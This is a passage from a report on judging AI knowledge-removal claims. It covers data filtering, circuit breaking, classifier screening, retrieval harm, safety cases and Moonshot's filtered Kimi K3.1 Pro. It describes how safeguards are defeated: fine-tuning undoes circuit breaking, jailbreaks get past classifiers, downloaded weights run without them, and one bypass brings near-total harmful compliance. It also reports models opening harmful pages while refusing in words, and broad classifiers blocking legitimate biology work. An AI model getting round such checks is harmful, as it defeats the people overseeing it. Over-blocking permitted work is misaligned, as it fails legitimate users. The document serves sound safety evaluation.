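of the unfiltered model's help. In the third row, it prevents 30 of the 34 points, or about 88%, even though the attacker has the text. This could happen if the task needed background knowledge that the text didn't contain.

The same calculation for the first row gives 50%, which sounds impressive even though the filter prevented only one point out of two. Researchers should report all three completion rates alongside the percentage.

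The difference between the two models is also harder to measure precisely. With 200 people in each group, the 30-point gain in the second row would have a 95% interval of about 21 to 39 points. The 4-point difference between the models would have an interval of about −6 to 14, so the trial couldn't show whether the filter had any effect. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 2,400 people in each group. Scoring partial progress would help, since a score based only on completion doesn't distinguish someone who fails at the last step from someone who never started.

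No published trial appears to have compared all three groups. Hong and colleagues gave neither group a set text and had no filtered model. Zhang and colleagues came closer on a long virology task, where everyone received the published paper the task was based on. People with models scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582, but the difference was not significant. Models helped on all seven of the other task sets. The researchers suspect that the paper removed the need to search the literature, as the marginal-risk argument would predict.

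However, that result only weakly supports the argument. The researchers gave the paper to the participants but not to the models, which had to find suitable sources themselves. The researchers also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. Since nobody attempted the task without the paper, it's unclear whether the paper or something else about the task explains the lack of gain.

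A full trial would need a filtered model strong enough to be useful, and the filtered models O'Brien and colleagues released are probably too small. Moonshot AI says it filtered the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a far stronger model, but a fair comparison would also need an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, which probably only Moonshot could supply.

Cost is less of an obstacle than timing. Righetti puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, most of it fixed, and says adding another model is straightforward once participants are in place. But four leading models came out while the trial was running. Righetti suggests running trials about twice a year instead of for every release, and tightening a model's safeguards if a later trial finds more risk than expected. That works for a closed model, but the developer of an open-weight model would need the result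 before release.

### Harm relative to what the attacker already knows

The same comparison has a mathematical form. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure harm by how far a model's answers move an attacker towards the correct answer to a forbidden question. Let p₀ be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer before using the model, and p₁ the probability afterwards. Then, in bits,

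> leakage = p₁ × log₂(p₁ / p₀).

The logarithm is the number of bits gained, as in the earlier comparison of a hint with an abstract. Multiplying by p₁ gives more weight to attackers who end up confident in the right answer. Moving from 10% to 90% and moving from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold increases, or gains of about 3.2 bits. But the leakage is about 2.9 bits in the first case and only 0.03 in the second, because the attacker still gives the right answer less than a 1% chance. If several answers would be harmful, the full definition adds up the leakage for each of them.

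When the attacker already has the text, p₀ should be their belief after reading it. The invented figures below show how much this matters for the enzyme question.

| Invented attacker | Before using the model | After using the model | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasn't seen the abstract | 25% | 97% | 1.90 bits |
| Has read and understood it | 96% | 97% | 0.01 bits |
| Has read it but couldn't follow it | 30% | 95% | 1.58 bits |

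The marginal-risk argument is right for the second attacker, because the model adds almost nothing. The third attacker has the same abstract but gains nearly as much from the model as someone who has never seen the abstract. A developer who wants to exclude texts the attacker already has should therefore also state whether the attacker can understand them.

Glukhov and colleagues used a language model as the attacker, so they could read its probabilities directly. Researchers would have to ask people how confident they are, and the answers may be unreliable. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, participants who said they were 100% confident scored about 45% with models and 35% without. The share of people who answer correctly is probably a better estimate of p₀ and p₁ than their stated confidence.

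The definition also leaves out help with doing the work. An attacker who is already certain of the right procedure has a p₀ of 100%, so the leakage can't be above zero, even if an agent then does months of programming for them. To measure the kind of help that changed O'Brien's mind, a trial has to record what people accomplish and how long it takes them.

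## Preventing a model from using knowledge it is given

To claim that a model fails even with the right paper in its prompt, a developer has to stop the model from using the paper as well as keep the facts out of its weights. Circuit breaking tries to do this inside the model, while classifiers do it from outside by checking user inputs and model outputs.

### How circuit breaking works

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) proposed circuit breaking as an alternative to refusal training. Refusal training leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can still get a harmful answer. Circuit breaking instead alters the model's representations, the lists of numbers its layers compute as it reads and writes, so it can interrupt a harmful answer that is already under way.

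The developer needs two collections of text, a forget set that should trigger the circuit breaker and a set of harmless text that shouldn't. The developer keeps one frozen copy of the model for comparison and attaches small trainable add-ons, called adapters, to another. At each step, both copies process the same text, and training adjusts the adapters to reduce

> loss = a × max(0, cosine similarity of h(forget text) and h₀(forget text)) + b × ‖h(other text) − h₀(other text)‖.

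Here h is the representation in the copy with adapters and h₀ is the one in the frozen copy. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. The first term turns the representation of forget text away from the original until the two are at right angles. It doesn't push the similarity further, towards −1, because a list with every sign reversed still contains the same information. The second term penalises any change to the representation of harmless text.

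Training starts with a at full strength and b at zero, and ends with the two equal, so the model first learns to scramble the forget text and then increasingly to leave everything else alone. RMU instead pushes all forget text towards one random list. Zou and colleagues also considered that version, but found that the right-angle version better balanced robustness and general ability.

They tested the method on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that already had refusal training. The model's compliance with harmful requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, on average across nine kinds of attack and one condition without an attack. Its score for conversation quality barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00.

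O'Brien and colleagues used circuit breaking against biology knowledge, with adapters at six layers. To use a pasted abstract, a model must turn it into representations from which later layers can pick out the relevant sentence. Circuit breaking scrambles those representations whether the fact comes from the weights or the prompt, while filtering leaves this processing intact. The scrambling explains why circuit-broken models often failed the open-book test.

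The scrambling is easy to undo because the adapters make a fairly small correction to a model that can still process the topic. Jain and colleagues (2023) similarly described fine-tuning in general as adding a thin "wrapper" around capabilities that remain underneath. Later fine-tuning has no loss term that preserves the scrambling, so the weights can drift away from the values that produce it. This is probably why even training on Wikipedia text was enough. Training on biology text should undo the scrambling more directly, because a model that scrambles the text is bad at predicting the next word.

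### Screening prompts and answers

Classifiers leave the main model unchanged. Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers in 2025 as a pair of smaller models, one to check prompts and one to check answers. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples based on a "constitution", a written set of rules for what to allow and block.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that some attacks got past separate prompt and answer classifiers because neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful by itself. It replaced them with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt while the main model is still writing. This should also help when a user pastes in a document, because an answer such as "use the second method" can't be understood without the document.

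Running a good classifier on every conversation takes a lot of compute, so the latest version works in two stages. The first is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the main model's internal activations, which takes almost no compute. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, a classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer.

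| System | Computing cost | Serious attacks found per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

An attack counts as serious if it gets answers to more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers spent about 1,736 hours and made roughly 198,000 attempts on the latest version. They found one serious attack, and none that worked on all eight questions.

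One attack is too few to prove that the latest version is more secure than the original pair. At the original rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found attacks that worked on every question against the version with two classifiers in sequence, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

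Getting past a classifier can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The difference suggests that a better attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with broader classifiers. A bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic later suspended and then restored access to the model. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that, in over 99% of cases, a new classifier blocks the jailbreak that prompted US export controls.

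A provider can make such a change overnight because every request goes through its computers. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without the classifiers. They can also leave out the probe because, although it uses the model's activations, it is a separate calculation.

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted for approved users. When Fable's classifiers detect a request on a restricted topic, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable scores similarly to Mythos where the classifiers don't trigger and similarly to Opus 4.8 where they do. A claim that the model fails at a task could therefore be true of the Fable service but false of its weights. Anyone claiming that the service gives no meaningful help would also have to account for the help that Opus 4.8 gives.

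### Harm with and without retrieval

When a model has a search tool, it can give a harmful answer from a page it retrieves or from its weights. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, measured both. They gave seven open-weight models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant web page and a tool for opening it. The models couldn't read the page before deciding whether to open it. Another model judged the answers, and

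> total harm = P(opens page) × P(harm after opening) + P(doesn't open page) × P(harm without opening).

Mistral-7B opened the page for only 7.8% of requests, but it answered harmfully every time it did. Counting only those answers gives a harm rate of 7.8% across all requests. The model also answered harmfully in 64.5% of the cases where it did not open the page, which brings the total to 67.2%.

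| Share of all requests | Opened the page | Harmful answer after opening it | Harmful answer without opening it | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 7.8% | 59.5% | 67.2% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 30.4% | 12.2% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 42.2% | 0.0% | 42.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 78.0% | 0.7% | 78.7% |

Across all seven models, harmful answers without the page added 11.2 percentage points on average. Most of this came from Mistral-7B, and the average for the other six is about 3 points. But counting only the answers without the page would be just as serious a mistake, because a developer who did this for Llama-3.1-8B would have found no harm.

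The relevant knowledge had not been removed from any of these models, so the study is useful mainly for its counting method. A successful removal should reduce the harm in answers that don't use the page, but it may do little to reduce the harm in answers that do.

Nawal and colleagues also found that models refused in writing alongside 33.6% of the tool calls they made for harmful requests. Testers therefore need to check the tool calls as well as the text of the answer. Safety warnings in the instructions or the tool's description reduced these calls by an average of 14.2 points. With both warnings, the models still opened the page for 6% to 72% of harmful requests.

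### What these measures cost legitimate users

Circuit breaking depends on the subject of a text, regardless of who is asking or why. A doctor who pastes in a paper about an outbreak, or a security engineer who needs help understanding a report on a flaw in their company's software, may get the same useless answer as an attacker.

A safeguard that takes the request into account can be more selective. When Nawal and colleagues asked the models only to summarise the same pages, the models opened them 95% to 100% of the time. But the request doesn't always reveal the purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Scientists also developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom.

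Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, partly because it preferred releasing early with broad classifiers to waiting weeks or months. After an update in August, about 85% fewer biology requests were sent to a weaker model in the company's tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

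Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are very likely harmless, because a classifier that blocked only clear cases would miss more of the dangerous ones. This safety margin has since become less disruptive for users. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before.

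The refusal rate of 0.05% in Cunningham and colleagues' study is a poor guide to how often requests would be refused if classifiers covered a whole subject, because the study's classifiers covered only a narrow set of weapons-related content. Fable 5's classifiers covered most of biology and chemistry as well as cybersecurity. Anthropic reported at launch that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% rate because it is only an upper limit and a session can contain many requests.

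A provider can lift a classifier for particular users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in biomedical research and cybersecurity to apply for Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions. The developer of an open-weight model can't make such exceptions, and both biologists and attackers could remove the circuit breaking by fine-tuning.

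### Keeping sensitive knowledge in a separate store

O'Brien and colleagues suggested that a provider could offer everyone a filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for vetted users. This depends on the model's ability to use text it was not trained on, which is also what makes resupply possible. Adding circuit breaking would defeat the purpose, because the model would then have trouble using the database.

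*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to factual knowledge in general. Software marks the factual phrases in the training text, and the model learns to predict the rest of the text and to produce a marker where each fact belongs. In the earlier enzyme example, it would produce the marker where "zinc" should go. The software then uses the model's internal state at that point to search an external database, inserts the closest match, and lets the model continue. A developer can change or delete a fact by editing the database, without retraining the model.

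The models are small, with 135 million and 360 million weights, but the larger one did about as well as GPT-4o mini on a test of factual questions and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is still unknown whether a much larger model would keep its facts as separate from its weights.

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested whether deleting a fact from the database makes it unavailable to an earlier model of this type. They ran 12,228 tests, each with the relevant fact deleted. With the database disconnected, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of cases, or about 13 times. This is good evidence that the weights held almost none of the deleted facts.

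With the rest of the database connected, the model still gave the deleted answer in 0.7% to 13.6% of cases, depending on the database, usually by drawing on similar entries. For example, a developer might delete the entry that names Washington as the US capital but leave one that names it as the seat of government. The 13.6% came from a database that the researchers had designed to be difficult, where the model answered only about 33% of questions correctly before the deletion. The model therefore kept roughly two-fifths of its accuracy on that database.

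Raeesi and Roed conclude that the database administrator, rather than the model, largely determines what the system forgets. For a dangerous topic, the administrator would have to find every entry that helps reconstruct a forbidden fact. This is much the same problem as deciding how broad a training-data filter should be.

A provider can control access to its own database, but it can't stop users from pasting in papers. If it releases the weights, users can also connect the model to a different database. External storage can therefore help support a no-trace claim, but it makes it harder to defend a claim that the model will fail with supplied text, because training has made the model good at using such text.

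### Whether screening makes filtering unnecessary

The argument that monitoring could make filtering redundant, raised in the debate over Wei's account, assumes that the screen is reliable. Its strength therefore depends on how often the screen fails and what the attacker has when it does.

Suppose the screen misses 1% of attempts. Suppose also that an unfiltered model gives useful help in 50% of the missed attempts, and a filtered model in 10% if the attacker has no relevant text and 45% if the attacker can supply it. The table shows how often an attempt would succeed in each case.

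| Invented figures | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted and screened, attacker has no text | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Hosted and screened, attacker has the text | 0.5% | 0.45% |
| Weights stolen or public, attacker has no text | 50% | 10% |
| Weights stolen or public, attacker has the text | 50% | 45% |

For the hosted model, the screen accounts for most of the reduction in the success rate, and filtering lowers the rate by at most 0.4 percentage points. That is at most four fewer successes in every 1,000 attempts, which could matter if one success could cause a catastrophe. Filtering would add nothing only if the screen never failed, and Anthropic considers it probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely.

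The second row may also underestimate the benefit of filtering, because it assumes that the screen is no better at catching an attacker who pastes in a dangerous paper than one who doesn't. A vague prompt might be enough to draw the facts out of an unfiltered model's weights, and the classifier would then have only the answer to check. With a filtered model, the facts have to enter through the prompt or a search result, so a classifier that reads the whole exchange has more to detect. Cunningham and colleagues didn't compare filtered models with unfiltered ones, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

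Filtering matters most once somebody has the weights and can run them without the screen, but this argument for filtering is stronger for open-weight models than for stolen ones. Anyone capable of stealing weights from a leading company probably has the relevant papers and experts who can read them, as in the bottom row of the table. Many users of an open-weight model wouldn't know which paper to look for, so the third row describes their situation better.

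Some attackers will try to fine-tune the missing knowledge back into the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting good training text for this could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. These requirements might stop someone working alone, but they would be a minor obstacle for a government.

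## Writing and judging a removal claim

After testing a model with the missing text in its prompt, and again after fine-tuning, a developer has to report the results in a few sentences. The claim "The model cannot do this" leaves out nearly all the conditions that determine whether it is true.

### A form of words

The wording below has a slot, in italics, for each of those conditions.

> As of *date*, after *method of removal*, *model and version* succeeds at *task* in at most *threshold* of cases when its context contains *contexts tested* and it can use *tools*. This still holds after fine-tuning on *amount and source of text* with *amount of computing power*. The tests represent *attacker*, who has *number* attempts. Under the same conditions, *baseline model* succeeds in *score* of cases.

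With the invented figures from the enzyme example, the claim might read:

> As of December 1, 2026, version 2 of the enzyme model, trained without documents on the enzyme and its chemical relatives, correctly answers at most 30% of four-option questions about them when it has no tools and only the question in its context. A model trained on the unfiltered documents scores 80% under the same conditions. These tests represent a student who has no papers and one attempt at each question. With a textbook chapter in its context, the filtered model scores up to 55%. The developer has not tested the filtered model after fine-tuning.

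This claim is much less impressive than "cannot", but another team could check it. The last sentence is an addition to the form. A developer who already knows which contexts make the claim false should name them, since users will find them anyway. Any slot can be filled with "Not tested", which is better than leaving it blank because readers may assume the answer they were hoping for.

The threshold has to suit the number of tasks tested. If a model fails all 20 tasks, its true success rate on similar tasks could still be about 14%. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1%, evaluators need about 300 failures in a row, because 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05.

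The form fits a failure claim. For a no-help claim, the success rates are those of people using the model, and the baseline is the success rate of similar people who have the same documents but no model.

### Why the claim needs a date

A released model's weights stay the same, but people keep writing better software for running it, and new papers and search tools add to what its context can contain. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of chain-of-thought, which substantially improved what language models could do by having them write out their reasoning before answering. Within about a year, O'Brien changed his mind about how much models help people who already have the text, mainly because agents had improved.

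Claims about what no current model can do go out of date even faster. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a test of cyberattack skills. Closed models began to succeed within months.

The provider of a closed model can treat the claim as valid for a set period after the test date, retest when that period ends, and withdraw the model if the claim no longer holds. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so people may still be using copies years later with software that didn't exist when the developer tested the model. The developer can truthfully say what the model failed to do on the test date, but needs a separate argument for any claim about the future.

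### Removal claims in a safety case

That argument would normally form part of a safety case, a structured explanation of why a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Clymer and colleagues borrowed the idea from industries in the UK that already use it. The simplest kind for AI is an inability argument, the claim that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if the developer released the weights and removed every restriction.

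Testing the catastrophe would be dangerous, so the developer chooses safer proxy tasks and has to establish five things about them. The form provides evidence for each.

| What the developer has to show | Slots in the form | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A model that fails the proxy tasks would also fail the dangerous ones | Task and threshold | A model that fails the proxy but manages a realistic version of the task |
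| The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning budget | A training run within the attacker's budget that restores the skill |
| Fine-tuning would have brought out the skill if the model had it | Baseline | The same training failing on a model known to have the skill |
| The model will keep failing for as long as people use it | Date and tools | Better software, a new search tool or newly published papers |
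| The testers are about as good as attackers at finding ways to succeed | Attacker and contexts tested | An outsider succeeding in a way the testers hadn't considered |

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models held up better against fine-tuning than against an abstract pasted into the prompt, even though fine-tuning seems the more drastic step. A developer could therefore satisfy the second row of the table and still overlook the easiest attack. Pasting in a paper belongs in the last row, among the methods that competent testers have to try.

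Clymer and colleagues classify unlearning as a control argument rather than an inability argument. Control arguments hold that a system is safe because of restrictions the developer maintains, such as monitoring, and their version of unlearning includes checking continuously that the model hasn't reacquired the knowledge. Control arguments also require secure weights, so the developer of an open-weight model can't use them and has to meet the stricter standard for inability. A removal that users can reverse is unlikely to meet that standard.

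Clymer and colleagues recommend demonstrating a margin of safety, for instance by showing that the model also fails easier versions of the task. A developer making a removal claim can do this by giving the model more help in context than an attacker is likely to have. If the model still fails with a textbook, a search tool and hints from an expert, modest improvements in software probably won't make the claim false. If it fails closed-book but succeeds when given one abstract, the claim has no margin of safety.

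They also suggest that reviewers read a "risk case" alongside the safety case, so that somebody has the job of arguing that the system is dangerous. For a removal claim, that person could start by looking for the shortest document that makes the model succeed.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability arguments, and that developers would eventually need other arguments because models would cross the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Removal might seem to postpone that need by keeping one capability low while the rest improve. Moonshot AI tried something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026.

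### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, especially reinforcement learning. Moonshot promises to release the weights by November 4. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, summarises the post's cybersecurity section in detail. Moonshot noticed that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. It traced the improvement to security material in the mid-training data (text used between pretraining and post-training) and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

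This filtering came later in training than it did in O'Brien and colleagues' work. K3.1 Pro builds on K3, so removing material from the later stages couldn't take out what K3 had learned in pretraining. The no-trace claim therefore can't be made about security knowledge in general, although it might hold for the specific material Moonshot left out.

Moonshot then tested the model on an in-house benchmark of real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The benchmark is called xdev-bench-hard, according to *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026). The model had to write a working attack, use it to run code of its choice in an isolated environment, and retrieve a hidden string.

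| Slot | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|
| Task and threshold | Exploiting real flaws; 81.0% solved, with no threshold for failure |
| Method of removal | Leaving security material out of mid-training and reinforcement learning |
| Contexts tested | The program's source code, the program itself and a short hint |
| Tools | An agent that could run code, with no strict limit on time or text |
| Fine-tuning budget | No result reported |
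| Attacker | By implication, someone with the vulnerable code, a hint and three attempts |
| Baseline | An otherwise similar build without the removal, 90.5% |
| Date | October 2026 |

The baseline is the most valuable entry, because few developers publish the score of a model trained without the removal.

The contexts make the score harder to interpret. An attacker would often have the source code, since much of the tested software is public, but might not have a hint. If the removal mainly made the model worse at noticing flaws, the hint would hide some of the effect. The gap could also overstate the loss of skill, because the flaws had already been disclosed and the unfiltered build's training data may have described some of them. A user could paste that information into the prompt. Moonshot could measure how much of the gap this would close by giving both builds the same published security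 articles and rerunning the test.

Fine-tuning is the largest omission for an open-weight model. Antipov notes that nobody yet knew how hard it would be to restore the weakened skills. The model's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even when heavily compressed, according to 问舟 (2026) in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. That is far too much for a home computer, so it would stop a hobbyist, but probably not an attacker who can rent a cluster of chips.

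### How large the reduction was

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports four scores from the in-house test. The last column converts each score into a number of tasks, assuming the test had 21.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
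| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

A writer could describe the effect of the removal in several ways, all of them correct:

> difference in score = 90.5 − 81.0 = 9.5 percentage points
>
> fewer successes = 9.5 / 90.5 ≈ 10%
>
> more failures = 19.0 / 9.5 = 2 times as many
>
> share of the improvement over K3 that the removal prevented = 9.5 / (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 17%

Describing the result as "twice as many failures" makes the safeguard sound stronger than describing it as "10% fewer successes." The number of successes matters more to an attacker, and it fell only slightly. An attacker can also make up for failures by trying again. If attempts were independent and every task equally hard, the released model's 81% success rate within three attempts would imply about 43% per attempt, compared with 54% for the unfiltered build. The released model would then need four or five attempts,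 instead of three, to match the unfiltered build's 90.5%. Real attempts are rarely independent, so it would probably need more.

The figure of 21 tasks is an inference from the scores. If each score is the share of tasks solved, a test with fewer than 200 tasks could produce all four scores only if the number of tasks was a multiple of 21. A test with 42 or 63 tasks is possible, but 21 is the simplest explanation.

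The whole measured effect of the removal is two tasks out of 21. If the two builds were equally capable and disagreed on exactly two tasks by chance, the unfiltered build would win both a quarter of the time. The released model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 95%. The test would therefore be weak evidence that the removal had any effect, although training on less security material probably made the model somewhat worse at security. The ten-task improvement over K3 is much too large to be luck.

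### What Moonshot said and what the headlines said

Moonshot said that it had removed certain material, that the released build scored lower than the comparison build, and that it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It didn't say that the model "cannot" exploit software. Maier adds that Moonshot considered K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

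The new Kimi model solved about 2.4 times as many tasks as its predecessor, K3, but AsiaOne's headline, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), could easily give the impression that it is worse at hacking than K3. "Curbs" is accurate only in comparison with a build that Moonshot hasn't released. The article gives both scores and mentions that the model outperformed its predecessor. Constantin's headline attributes the cut to Moonshot, and the article also includes K3's score, which readers need to see how capable the released model is.

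Moonshot's statement about the frontier is an argument from comparison with other systems. It can't be an inability argument, because that would depend on the model failing the proxy tasks, and it solves 81% of them. The comparison with closed models also favors Moonshot, because their providers' safeguards limit what attackers can do with them. The best open-weight model already available would be a fairer baseline. DeepSeek's model scored higher than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test, but perhaps by a single task.

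An outside test put the two models in the opposite order. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) runs a Cyber Index, which combines three benchmarks of how well agents find and fix software flaws. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports scores of 64 for K3.1 Pro, 57 for a version of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and 41 for K3. On a related test called CyberGym-E2E-AA, K3.1 Pro scored 95% and K3 58%. These tests are meant for defense, but attackers also need to find flaws. The results date from October, before the weights were public. They don't show what the removal achieved, because Artificial Analysis had no unfiltered build to test.

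The weights are now available to download from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. On November 9, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. With a simple bypass, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. The test measured the model's willingness to help, so it doesn't settle how much skill the removal took away. It does mean the refusals give little reason to discount the 81%.

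### Three versions of the claim

The first version is false.

> Kimi K3.1 Pro cannot carry out cyberattacks, because Moonshot removed hacking knowledge from its training.

The model wrote working attacks for most of the flaws in Moonshot's own test. The reason given is also wrong, because Moonshot removed material only from the later stages of training, and the model learned much of the relevant skill from ordinary programming.

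A more careful writer might try this:

> Moonshot's data filtering substantially reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to exploit software flaws.

This is harder to dismiss because the released build did score lower. But "substantially" is a poor description of a 10% fall in successes, which may be a difference of two tasks. Readers may also assume that the comparison is with K3, and that the reduction survives fine-tuning or holds when a user supplies security documents.

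The third version keeps to the evidence.

> In October 2026, Moonshot AI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81.0% of the tasks in its in-house exploit test within three attempts. The model had the source code, the program, a short hint and the ability to run code. Security material had been removed from its mid-training and reinforcement learning. An otherwise similar build that kept this material solved 90.5%. The difference may be as small as two tasks. The result doesn't cover fine-tuned versions or users who supply further security documents, and it doesn't show that the model can't exploit flaws or that it gives attackers no meaningful help.

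The full claim is far longer than a headline, but Moonshot could shorten it to "removing security data lowered the score from 90.5% to 81.0% on our test" without misleading anyone, as long as the short version linked to the full one.

### Common faults

The most common mistake is using closed-book evidence to support an open-book claim. The developer writes that the model "cannot" do something, without qualification, but describes the test only as a set of questions. Anyone judging the claim should check what else was in the prompt and whether the model could search. If the developer mentions neither, the evidence applies only to a user with no documents, and the developer should state that limit in the claim.

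Papers often use multiple-choice scores in place of tests on actual tasks. A reader can spot this when a claim about what an attacker could do rests on a percentage, and guessing would score 25%. Even careful researchers use such proxies. Clymer and colleagues illustrate theirs with a model that correctly answers more than 50% of a set of questions about bioweapon development. On the WMDP biology questions, always choosing the longest answer scores within four percentage points of 50%. An agent that does badly on multiple-choice questions may also do much better at a task when it can look things up and correct its mistakes.

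A claim with no unfiltered baseline usually gives a single score, or compares the model with its predecessor or a competitor. Such comparisons can mislead, as the K3.1 Pro figures show. The filtered model scored 47.7 points higher than K3, which could be misread as evidence that removing security data improved its hacking ability. It scored 4.7 points lower than DeepSeek's model, and a company could present that gap as the effect of filtering even though the two models differ in many other ways. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini had a milder form of the same weakness.

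Developers may also report refusal as inability. This is hard to spot in a summary, because a refused question and a wrong answer both count as failures unless the testers reported refusals separately. A low score from the released version of a model, with no attempt to get past its refusals, is a warning sign. So is a score well below 25% on four-option questions, since a model that lacked the knowledge would get about a quarter right by guessing.
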